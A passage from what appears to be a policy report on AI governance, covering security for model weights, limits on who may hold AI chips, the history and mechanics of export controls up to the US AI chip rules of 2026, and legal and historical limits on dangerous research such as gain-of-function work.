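Limiting the number of copies doesn't work for model weights, because anyone with one copy can make more. A rule has to limit who may hold them. Miotti lists information security among the duties for models between the two thresholds, and the EU AI Act already requires adequate cybersecurity for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and for the buildings that house them, but neither text specifies what level of security is adequate.

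A licence to hold model weights could be based on the licences for dangerous chemicals. It would name a responsible holder, list every full copy of the weights and confine the copies to a few machines. Encryption could ensure that no employee can open the weights alone, and the holder would have to report a loss within hours.

The holder could also limit how fast data leaves its network. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte. At one megabit per second, a thief would need three months to send that much. The limit could not apply to the answers a company sends its customers, so a thief might hide pieces of the file among them. Compressing the file would also shorten the transfer.

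These measures protect model weights that their owner wants to keep, but they do much less to show a rival government that the owner has given them up. Developers train a model on many chips at once and save copies along the way, so even an honest company may have trouble listing every copy. A dishonest company could extract the weights from its own secure hardware far more easily than a foreign spy could. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

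Once a company publishes a model's weights, no one can control who holds them. Governments could order websites to remove the file and cloud companies to stop running the model, which would reduce casual use. They could not reach copies on private drives, just as film studios have never managed to remove pirated films from the internet, even though piracy is illegal. If a developer has shared the file with only a few partners, the police might stop it spreading further, but they could not prove they had succeeded.

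This matters more as open models improve. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in November that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. The chip limit would not stop anyone from running such a model, because sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which Barnett estimates is enough for even the largest open models.

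### Costs, power and chips already sold

Under hardware limits, some legitimate users would lose control of their machines, which Scher and colleagues consider a modest burden because so many organisations rent computing power over the internet. Others would be unable to train the models they had planned. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs only about $1 million, so the ban would affect many universities and start-ups as well as the largest companies. The drafters reply that people could keep using existing models, and that the technical body could exempt safe projects in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. These exemptions would help specialists more than developers of general-purpose software. Leaving chips idle or restricted also sacrifices more than it used to. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the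 capacity to supply it.

The rule would also favour whoever runs the approved facilities. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Barnett wants governments to limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards renting, which would make chips easier to track and probably increase the five companies' share. Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that their plan helps authoritarians by arguing that the present race is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That may be true, but it does not help a small company that has to rent chips from a competitor. Drafters could at least require approved facilities to rent to all lawful customers on equal terms.

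Governments outside the leading pair would object to needing those two countries' approval for even small projects. If a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs $1 million, one of 10²² costs about $10,000. A Brazilian hospital planning a project slightly above that size would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, unless it qualified for an exemption. States that resented the nuclear treaty's division of countries into two classes would see a similar division here.

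The growing number of AI chips already in use makes it harder to limit who may hold them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips around the start of 2026. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

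Scher and colleagues defend searching for old chips against critics who think it pointless because new ones will soon outnumber them. They argue that the danger depends on how many chips stay hidden, whatever their share of the total. They are right, but this also makes their plan demanding. If governments found 99.99 per cent of 15 million chips, the remaining 1,500 could complete a banned run in eight days. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Because ownership is concentrated, the first 90 per cent are easier to find than they were in 2024, but the number left over is probably larger.

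The objection that thresholds become outdated has strengthened the most. MIRI's draft handles this problem better than the alternatives. It would let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. Miotti's treaty relies instead on a yearly conference. But quick amendments help only until the limits are low enough to cover consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those machines, and think it would be wrong to try. MIRI has since noted that recent data suggest progress much faster than threefold a year. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without adding to its training total, by letting it compute for longer on each problem.

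The draft's treatment of existing models is also out of date. Written in August 2025, it lets people run them freely on the grounds that there was no clear sign any could do much to help build superintelligence. A year later, Barnett still described existing systems as not catastrophically dangerous. Since then, OpenAI has given two of its models its "Critical" rating for hacking, and AI agents do a growing share of AI research. If one of today's models is already too dangerous to run unsupervised, a limit meant to slow training is the wrong size, because inspectors would have to find every machine able to run the model, and a single server with eight chips may be enough.

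## Controlling exports of dual-use technology, including AI

Export controls require sellers to get a licence from their own government before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The buyer's government does not have to agree, so a few supplier countries can introduce controls within weeks. Western governments used them against Soviet industry and later against nuclear, chemical and missile programmes. In 2022 the United States applied them to AI chips.

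### How a control works, with missiles as the example

Seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. It now has 35 members, who write a shared control list and enforce it under their own laws. The strictest entry covers any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The estimated weight of a simple nuclear warhead was 500 kilograms, and 300 kilometres was about the shortest range a regional power would need to deliver one. Members rarely export systems that reach both limits, and they promise not to export factories for making them. They judge less capable systems case by case.

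MTCR members assess a missile by the best combination of range and payload it could achieve, rather than its advertised figures, because a missile can usually fly further with a lighter load. One advertised as carrying 800 kilograms over 250 kilometres might carry 500 kilograms beyond 300. Manufacturers still design to the limit; Russia, for example, advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms.

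Such limits also go out of date. The MTCR's drafters treated drones as a type of cruise missile, so large surveillance drones later fell under the strictest rule. When the United States could not persuade every member to relax that rule, it decided on its own in 2020 to treat drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour as less capable systems. China, which is not a member, was already selling similar drones in the Middle East.

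No export control list can name everything a weapons programme needs. Before 1991, Iraq bought many ordinary machine tools and components that were not on any list. Supplier governments responded with catch-all controls, which require a licence for any item if the seller knows or suspects that it will go into a forbidden weapon. Officials can also write to a seller directly to require a licence. The US government did this to Nvidia in August 2022, six weeks before it published its first rule on AI chips.

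The seller then applies for a licence. According to CustomsMobile, which republishes American trade regulations, an exporter of AI chips must attach a purchase order and state the combined processing performance of the shipment, and officials generally license no more than the order specifies. They decide under a published review policy, such as a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. A government can therefore allow or block a trade by changing the review policy, without changing the control list.

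Checking the end user is the hardest step. Officials compare buyers against lists of barred companies and sometimes visit them, but a barred buyer can set up a new company or buy second-hand. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes reports that Ukrainian investigators found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots, in a Russian cruise missile and in drones that chose their own targets. The drones killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Nvidia said it did not sell the product in Russia but that it was available on resale markets. The Jetson falls far below the American thresholds for AI chips, so a rule aimed at large AI models does little to keep AI out of small weapons.

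American law allows up to 20 years in prison for deliberately violating export controls, but large firms are more afraid of the government cutting them off from American suppliers. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone equipment that had broken an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. After an appeal from Xi Jinping, Donald Trump lifted the ban in exchange for a $1 billion fine and new management.

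### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in 1950 without a treaty. Its members, eventually 17, were most of NATO plus Japan and Australia. They kept lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods that they would not sell to communist countries, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. Soviet computers fell behind Western ones in these years, but central planning explains at least part of the gap.

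CoCom's worst known failure involved a company in a member country. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and a Norwegian arms manufacturer supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler model. A Japanese court fined the company two million yen, a small fraction of the sale price, and gave two of its managers suspended sentences. CoCom had no power to punish anyone, so it depended on its members to enforce the rules. The US Congress eventually banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years.

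CoCom closed in 1994, when its members wanted to trade with Russia. Four informal regimes now coordinate most supplier controls.

| Regime | Formed | Members | Main subject | What prompted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 | Nuclear material, reactors and related dual-use goods | India's 1974 nuclear test |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 43, including the EU | Chemicals, pathogens and equipment for making weapons from them | Iraq's use of chemical weapons |
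| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 | Rockets, drones and their parts | The spread of missiles able to carry nuclear warheads |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Conventional arms and other dual-use goods | The end of CoCom |

Wassenaar is looser than CoCom was, because no member can veto another's sale and the arrangement names no target countries. But members must agree unanimously on every change to the control list, and Russia, which is a member, has blocked many proposed additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Other members have responded by adopting the same controls separately. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, covered quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and gave easier terms to countries with equivalent controls. This gets around the Russian veto,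 but a government outside the group has no agreed list to copy and less reason to regard the controls as a common standard.

### Two thresholds that aged badly

Governments based export controls on computer speed long before AI chips. In 1996 the United States required a licence to sell computers capable of more than 7,000 million theoretical operations per second to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China. By 2002 it had raised the limit to 190,000 million, about 27 times as high, because ordinary machines kept reaching it. Apple joked in a 1999 advertisement that its desktop computer was so powerful that the government classed it as a weapon. Buyers could also link many unlicensed machines into a faster one, so limiting the speed of each machine did not reliably limit a laboratory's total computing power.

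Wassenaar's 2013 listing of intrusion software went wrong because of its wording. Britain and France wanted to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments. The members defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring or defeats protections on a device, and then extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. They controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, which nobody gets a licence for before planting it on a victim's phone.

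Security researchers do much the same work as spyware developers. To show that a flaw is serious, a researcher writes code that exploits it and sends the code to the software's maker, who may be in another country. When the United States published a draft export rule in 2015, researchers and companies objected that they would need licences to report flaws, and perhaps even to discuss them with foreign colleagues in the same office. That year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a Tokyo contest where researchers demonstrate new attacks, because of the legal complications. The United States dropped its draft, and in 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

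The damage to research therefore consisted partly of delay and caution, and it is hard to measure. The listing's benefit was also doubtful. Italy applied it and then gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general export licence, which it revoked only in 2016. The listing also fits AI badly because it covers systems specially designed for intrusion, and a general-purpose model that can find and exploit software flaws was not designed only for that.

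### Measuring an AI chip

American rules on AI chips combine two numbers. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines the first, total processing performance (TPP), as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations, as it does in manufacturers' figures, so one can usually take the speed from a data sheet and multiply it by the number of bits in each number. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a designer from avoiding the limit by using shorter numbers, which make a chip faster but each calculation less precise.

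The engineer Glenn Lockwood lists an H100's peak speed as 989.4 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,978.9 trillion at 8 bits:

989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830

1,978.9 × 8 ≈ 15,830

The two results agree. Data sheets often show a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many zeros, but the rule excludes this shortcut.

The second number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It stops a company from selling many small chips that add up to a large one. A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it meets any of these conditions:

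- its TPP is 4,800 or more;
- its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6;
- its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2.

Nvidia designed three chips to fall just outside these limits. Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* compares one of them, the H20, with the H100. The table below applies the formula to all three.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | TPP | Area, mm² | Density | Position |
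| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 989.4 | 15,830 | 814 | 19.4 | More than three times the top limit |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 32 below the 2,400 limit |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Just below the density limit of 3.2 |
| L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | 56 below the 1,600 limit |

The H20 is a large H100-type chip with much of its processing power disabled. Its size helps it comply, because a chip with the same TPP but an area under 740 square millimetres would exceed the density limit. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported on all three chips in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, about three weeks after the government announced the limits. Nvidia already had samples by then.

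They also found that the H20 would run language models over 20 per cent faster than the H100. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance, but Nvidia gave it faster memory, and a chip running a model for users spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. TPP is a much better measure of a chip's usefulness for training than for running a finished model. This matters more now than it did in 2023, because so much progress now comes from running finished models.

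### American rules from 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Rule | Result for Chinese buyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Licence for chips above limits on both processing performance and link speed | Lost the A100 and H100; Nvidia offered versions with slower links |
| October 2023 | Density test replaced the link test | Lost those versions; Nvidia offered the H20 |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licences for advanced chips and for some model weights | Little change, because most of the chips already needed a licence |
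| April to July 2025 | Licence for the H20, then a promise to grant it | A pause of about three months |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Possible legal access to a much stronger chip |
| December 2026 | Three bills in the annual defence bill | Would bar stronger chips for at least 18 months |

The first export rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), cited China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030 and the military uses of supercomputers. It applied to chips that had a processing performance of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 barely exceeded the first limit and exactly met the second, so Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip as the A800. The H800, a modified H100, kept nearly all of the original chip's performance for AI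 work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this route with the simpler tests used today. The rule also covered Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, which had a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia soon sold Chinese gamers a slower version with a TPP of about 4,700. In one year, the government's restrictions had expanded from specialised hardware to a consumer product, much as had happened with Apple's desktop computer.

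In its last week, the Biden administration tried to control AI chip sales worldwide. Allied countries would have had almost unrestricted access to chips, while most others would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s at 15,830 TPP each. According to a timeline by Caixin Global (2025), the administration also introduced controls on model weights that month. The rule required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, except to trusted companies and countries.

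American export law does not restrict published information, and the rule's control on weights exempted open-weight models. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in Brazil, but not to publish them for anyone to download, including laboratories in China. The control therefore depended on companies wanting to keep their weights secret, though few developers would give away their most valuable model to avoid applying for a licence. The drafters probably had no better option under existing law. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Officials said the rule burdened companies and treated friendly countries as second-class.

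A companion rule of January 2025 dealt with chip factories. In 2024 analysts had opened a Huawei AI processor and found a part made by TSMC, which Huawei could not legally buy. Under the new rule, a factory must presume that an advanced chip is above the limits unless an approved designer attests otherwise, or an approved packager or the factory itself confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The rule is better designed than most of the others because it puts the check where there are few companies to supervise.

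Policy on Nvidia's sales then changed several times. The government stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). JD Supra, a site for lawyers' briefings, puts the payment at 25 per cent.

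The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,830 and, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, has a TPP of about 20,900. The government seems to have set the threshold to include these two chips, whereas Nvidia had adapted its products to earlier thresholds.

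Exporters have to meet several conditions. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, so a company that had shipped 600,000 at home could send at most 300,000. Sales must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. The buyer has to screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users based in China, Russia and six other places. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples from each shipment. Because the Constitution forbids a tax on exports, the government can instead collect its share as an import tariff when Taiwanese-made chips enter the country for testing.

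Congress has since moved to tighten the rules. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval the leaders needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The Business Times reported in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that the House's final version on 9 December included all three, and it expected Congress to pass the defence bill within days.

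The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes two other bills as they stood in September. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have location tracking and exporters to tell the government if a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The Match Act would press allied governments to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to factories in adversary countries. If they refused, the United States would apply its own licensing rules to their companies. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, and an industry group that includes Nvidia, OpenAI and Google said that tracking would make foreign customers distrust American products.

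### European and Chinese controls

The European Union has one list of dual-use goods, under a 2021 regulation, but national governments issue the licences. The regulation has catch-all clauses for weapons of mass destruction and for military use in countries under an arms embargo. Another covers surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression, the harm that the intrusion software listing was meant to prevent. In 2025 the European Commission added quantum computers and some chips and chipmaking equipment that Wassenaar members could not agree to list. The EU has no equivalent of the American TPP limits for China and no export control on model weights as such.

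Europe's most important export control on AI comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced lithography machines to China, and since 2023 it has required licences for some older ones. These decisions followed heavy American pressure. They restrict China's ability to make its own advanced chips, which limits on the sale of finished chips do not.

China passed a general export control law in 2020 and brought its dual-use rules together in 2024. Since 2020, its list of restricted technologies has included algorithms that recommend content to users, which gave Beijing a say over the sale of TikTok's American business. China's strongest controls are on minerals, because it refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In October 2025 it announced that foreign-made goods containing traces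 of Chinese rare earths would need export licences, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential. After Trump and Xi reached a truce, it suspended these rules for a year.

Beijing used the same method as Washington, including claiming authority over goods made abroad. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that copying even part of the mineral supply chain will cost the United States hundreds of billions of dollars and take many years. It also says that US controls have badly hurt American makers of chip equipment. Before restricting a rival's supplies, a government should therefore work out what the rival can restrict in return.

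### Do the chip controls work?

China has much less AI hardware than the United States. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more energy for the same work.

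The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which argued against the H200 sales, forecast that Chinese output of AI chips would be only 1 to 2 per cent of American output in 2026. It noted that Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before the end of 2027. The restrictions on chipmaking machines probably explain more of this shortage than those on finished chips, because with those machines Chinese factories could have made their own replacements sooner.

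The gap between the models is much smaller. The two open-weight models that AISI found four to seven months behind on hacking tasks are both Chinese. A rough calculation shows how surprising that is. At the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a developer with 7 per cent of a rival's compute and the same algorithms would need this long to catch up with the rival's present model:

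ln(1 ÷ 0.07) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.4 years

The measured lag is less than a quarter of that. Part of the difference comes from the comparison itself, because developers trained the mid-2026 models on smaller clusters than Colossus 2, and one pair of sites does not represent two countries. Hacking tests may also understate the lag in other skills. But Chinese developers have several ways to get around a shortage of legal chips.

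Smuggling is the most direct way around export controls. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* notes that prosecutors revealed a case involving $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each, on the day that Trump announced legal H200 sales. Prosecutors are also examining whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, helped divert chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, so relying on them makes a large project more expensive but not impossible.

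Renting chips is cheaper and mostly legal. American export controls apply when a chip crosses a border, but a customer in Shanghai who uses a data centre in Malaysia sends only data across borders. At $2 per chip per hour, 16,000 H100s for 65 days would cost about $50 million, which a large company can afford. In June 2026 Representatives John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer proposed a bill to narrow this gap. It would require American cloud companies to check who is training models on their machines, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). Reporting suspected misuse would be voluntary, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Foreign cloud companies with American chips would be harder to regulate, and they may be more likely to host Chinese customers.

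In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This requires no chips from the company being copied. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation breaks the American companies' terms of use but is not in itself illegal. An export control could hardly stop it, because the exported item is an ordinary answer. Companies can look for accounts that ask suspiciously many questions, but a careful customer can spread the questions over thousands of accounts.

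China can also replace American chips with its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that controls hand the Chinese market to local rivals. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that domestic products would make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026. It also says the Chinese government discourages companies from buying American chips "unless absolutely necessary". The Institute for Progress replied that Chinese factories cannot meet demand, so American sales would add to China's total rather than displace local chips. It estimated that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, but at most about seven times as much if H200 sales were unlimited.

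Sales so far have been smaller than either side expected. In January an American official said that China was rejecting the H200, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). The government issued licences in May, but Roll Call reports that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. Two senators quoted in IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) say the licences cover hundreds of thousands of chips, so deliveries could still grow. The weak demand is awkward for Nvidia, because it suggests that China will build its own industry whether or not Americans sell to it, and for opponents of the sales, who predicted that Chinese companies would buy in large numbers.

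The controls have therefore probably made China's largest training projects smaller and more expensive, and have given the United States some extra months, but they have not kept a dangerous capability away from China for long. They are a modest success at limiting how many countries can train a frontier model, but close to a failure at limiting who can use one, since anyone can download the Chinese models that trail the frontier.

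### Safety or rivalry?

American officials have justified the controls in several ways. In 2022 they said they aimed to stop China from producing advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction (quoted in Winston & Strawn, *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China’s Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries*, 2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) argued that frontier AI could improve the design of such weapons and that building it takes advanced chips. When the government allowed H200 sales a year later, the bureau said in a press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

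The details of the rules fit rivalry better than safety. If the H200 is dangerous in Chinese hands, a 25 per cent fee does not make it less so. The cap of half of American shipments keeps China behind the United States, but it is not tied to how much computing power would be safe. No export rule stops an American company from training a model of any size at home. Beijing also sees the controls as rivalry. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports its protest that the three bills would disrupt the world's chip supply.

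Supporters can reply that a rule may reduce danger whatever the motive behind it. CoCom openly served one side in the Cold War, yet few people regret that it made some Soviet weapons harder to build. If there are fewer developers at the frontier, fewer might release something catastrophic, and a lead of several months gives the leading companies time they could spend on testing. This last argument holds only if they do spend it on testing, and a government that cites the Chinese threat to justify the controls can also cite it to justify faster development.

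Export controls can also undermine a future agreement. The plans to limit who may hold AI chips depend on there being only one advanced supply chain, and each year of controls gives China more reason to build a second one that foreigners cannot inspect. But China has wanted its own chip industry since long before 2022, and a country short of chips may have more to gain from a deal than one with plenty.

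Some countries resent the Nuclear Suppliers Group's restrictions, but its members can point to a treaty that promises those countries peaceful nuclear technology in return. American chip controls offer China nothing comparable. Drafters could offer a similar exchange by licensing chips for data centres that accept inspection, and holding American data centres to the same terms. Some of the tools would carry over from the present rules, including customer checks, testing of shipments and location tracking. Governments will find it difficult to share a tracking system if one of them introduces it alone. In July 2025, two months after members of Congress first proposed tracking, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a hidden means of control.

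## Restricting dangerous research: nuclear physics, cryptography and biology

Export controls limit who receives existing knowledge. Governments can also restrict the research that produces such knowledge, but the law gives scientists more protection than chip exporters.

### What the law protects

Members of the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights promise to "respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says in its *General comment No. 25* (2020) that this includes the freedom to choose the aims and methods of research and to cooperate across borders. A government may limit the freedom only by law, for the general welfare, and by the least restrictive means that would work. The committee accepts that rules on how scientists work can be necessary, for instance to protect people who take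 part in experiments, but says that a limit on what they study carries "a strict burden of justification". A rule that an experiment must take place in a sealed laboratory is therefore easier to defend than a rule that nobody may investigate the question.

The economic and social covenant's drafters left national security off the list of acceptable grounds for limiting rights, so a ban meant to prevent a pandemic fits the covenant better than one meant to preserve a military lead. The companion covenant on civil and political rights protects the freedom to seek and share information, but allows limits necessary for national security. The United States has ratified only the civil and political covenant and China only the economic and social one, so neither treaty binds both countries.

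Under Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research must be "free of constraint", but Article 52 allows limits that have a basis in law, are proportionate and preserve the essence of the right. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. The Supreme Court has never recognised a right to conduct experiments, and it gives the government wide freedom to choose what to fund. Officials have therefore found it much easier to withdraw a research grant than to stop a paper from being published.

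### Voluntary restraint: Asilomar

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Nobody is known to have broken the halt. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated risk, but to keep a few experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them two years later, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

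The scientists made the decisions themselves, which meant pausing some experiments for seven months and taking extra precautions for a few years. The delay did not stop the new industry, and by 1978 bacteria were making human insulin. NIH did not propose replacing the guidelines until August 2026, when its *Request for Comment* (2026) outlined a policy that would cover all biohazards and would reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

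The controls on genetic engineering were imperfect. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone an insulin gene used materials that NIH had not yet certified. Asilomar's organisers had also left biological weapons off the agenda, while the Soviet Union was beginning to bring genetic engineering into its secret weapons programme.

Nuclear physicists had tried something similar with less success. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused and published. American journals began withholding papers on fission in 1940, but two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed their absence, inferred that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

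### Funding conditions: American rules on pathogens

American rules on dangerous pathogen research are conditions of federal funding. They mainly concern gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how it might evolve.

| Year | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| 2012 | Federal agencies review the work they fund on 15 pathogens and toxins |
| 2014 | Universities must review such work too; a separate pause stops new funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS |
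| 2017 | The pause ends; a government panel reviews proposals likely to create a possible pandemic pathogen |
| 2024 | One policy replaces the earlier rules and covers more experiments |
| 2025 | An executive order suspends funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research |
| 2026 | A funding ban covers seven kinds of result, with any pathogen |

The government announced the first of these rules in March 2012, as Akst reported at the time in *Risky Research Review*. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), officials could end a project's funding or classify the research if milder measures were not enough. The 2014 pause initially stopped 21 projects, and NIH later let about half of them continue. The panel set up in 2017 reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years, which critics took as a sign that too few proposals reached it.

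A 2022 case at Boston University showed how uncertain the boundaries were. NIH rebuked the university for not seeking permission before researchers altered the virus that causes COVID-19. The government learned of the experiment too late to decide whether to allow it. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022), the altered virus was less lethal to mice than the original strain, despite headlines suggesting the reverse, so the experiment was probably less dangerous than the public believed.

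The 2024 policy was an attempt to fix this. It required special review for more studies, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that an earlier proposal had gone further. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but complained that the public would learn little about the research under review. The policy was due to apply from 6 May 2025, but the day before, Donald Trump signed an order to replace it within 120 days. That deadline passed in September with no new policy, and Reason (2025) found indications that NIH was still funding risky virus research.

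The United States Government (2026) finally published the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these results, if serious harm to society could follow:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of life's normal molecules;
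- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- creating or rebuilding an extinct or eradicated agent.

Before applying for a grant, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the work might fall under the ban. If it might, the researcher and a university committee of at least five experts assess the risks and benefits. A single national body then recommends, normally within 90 days, whether to fund a version of the project redesigned to avoid the forbidden result. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers said their work was unaffected. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a forbidden result must stop work at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their federal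 grants and become ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years.

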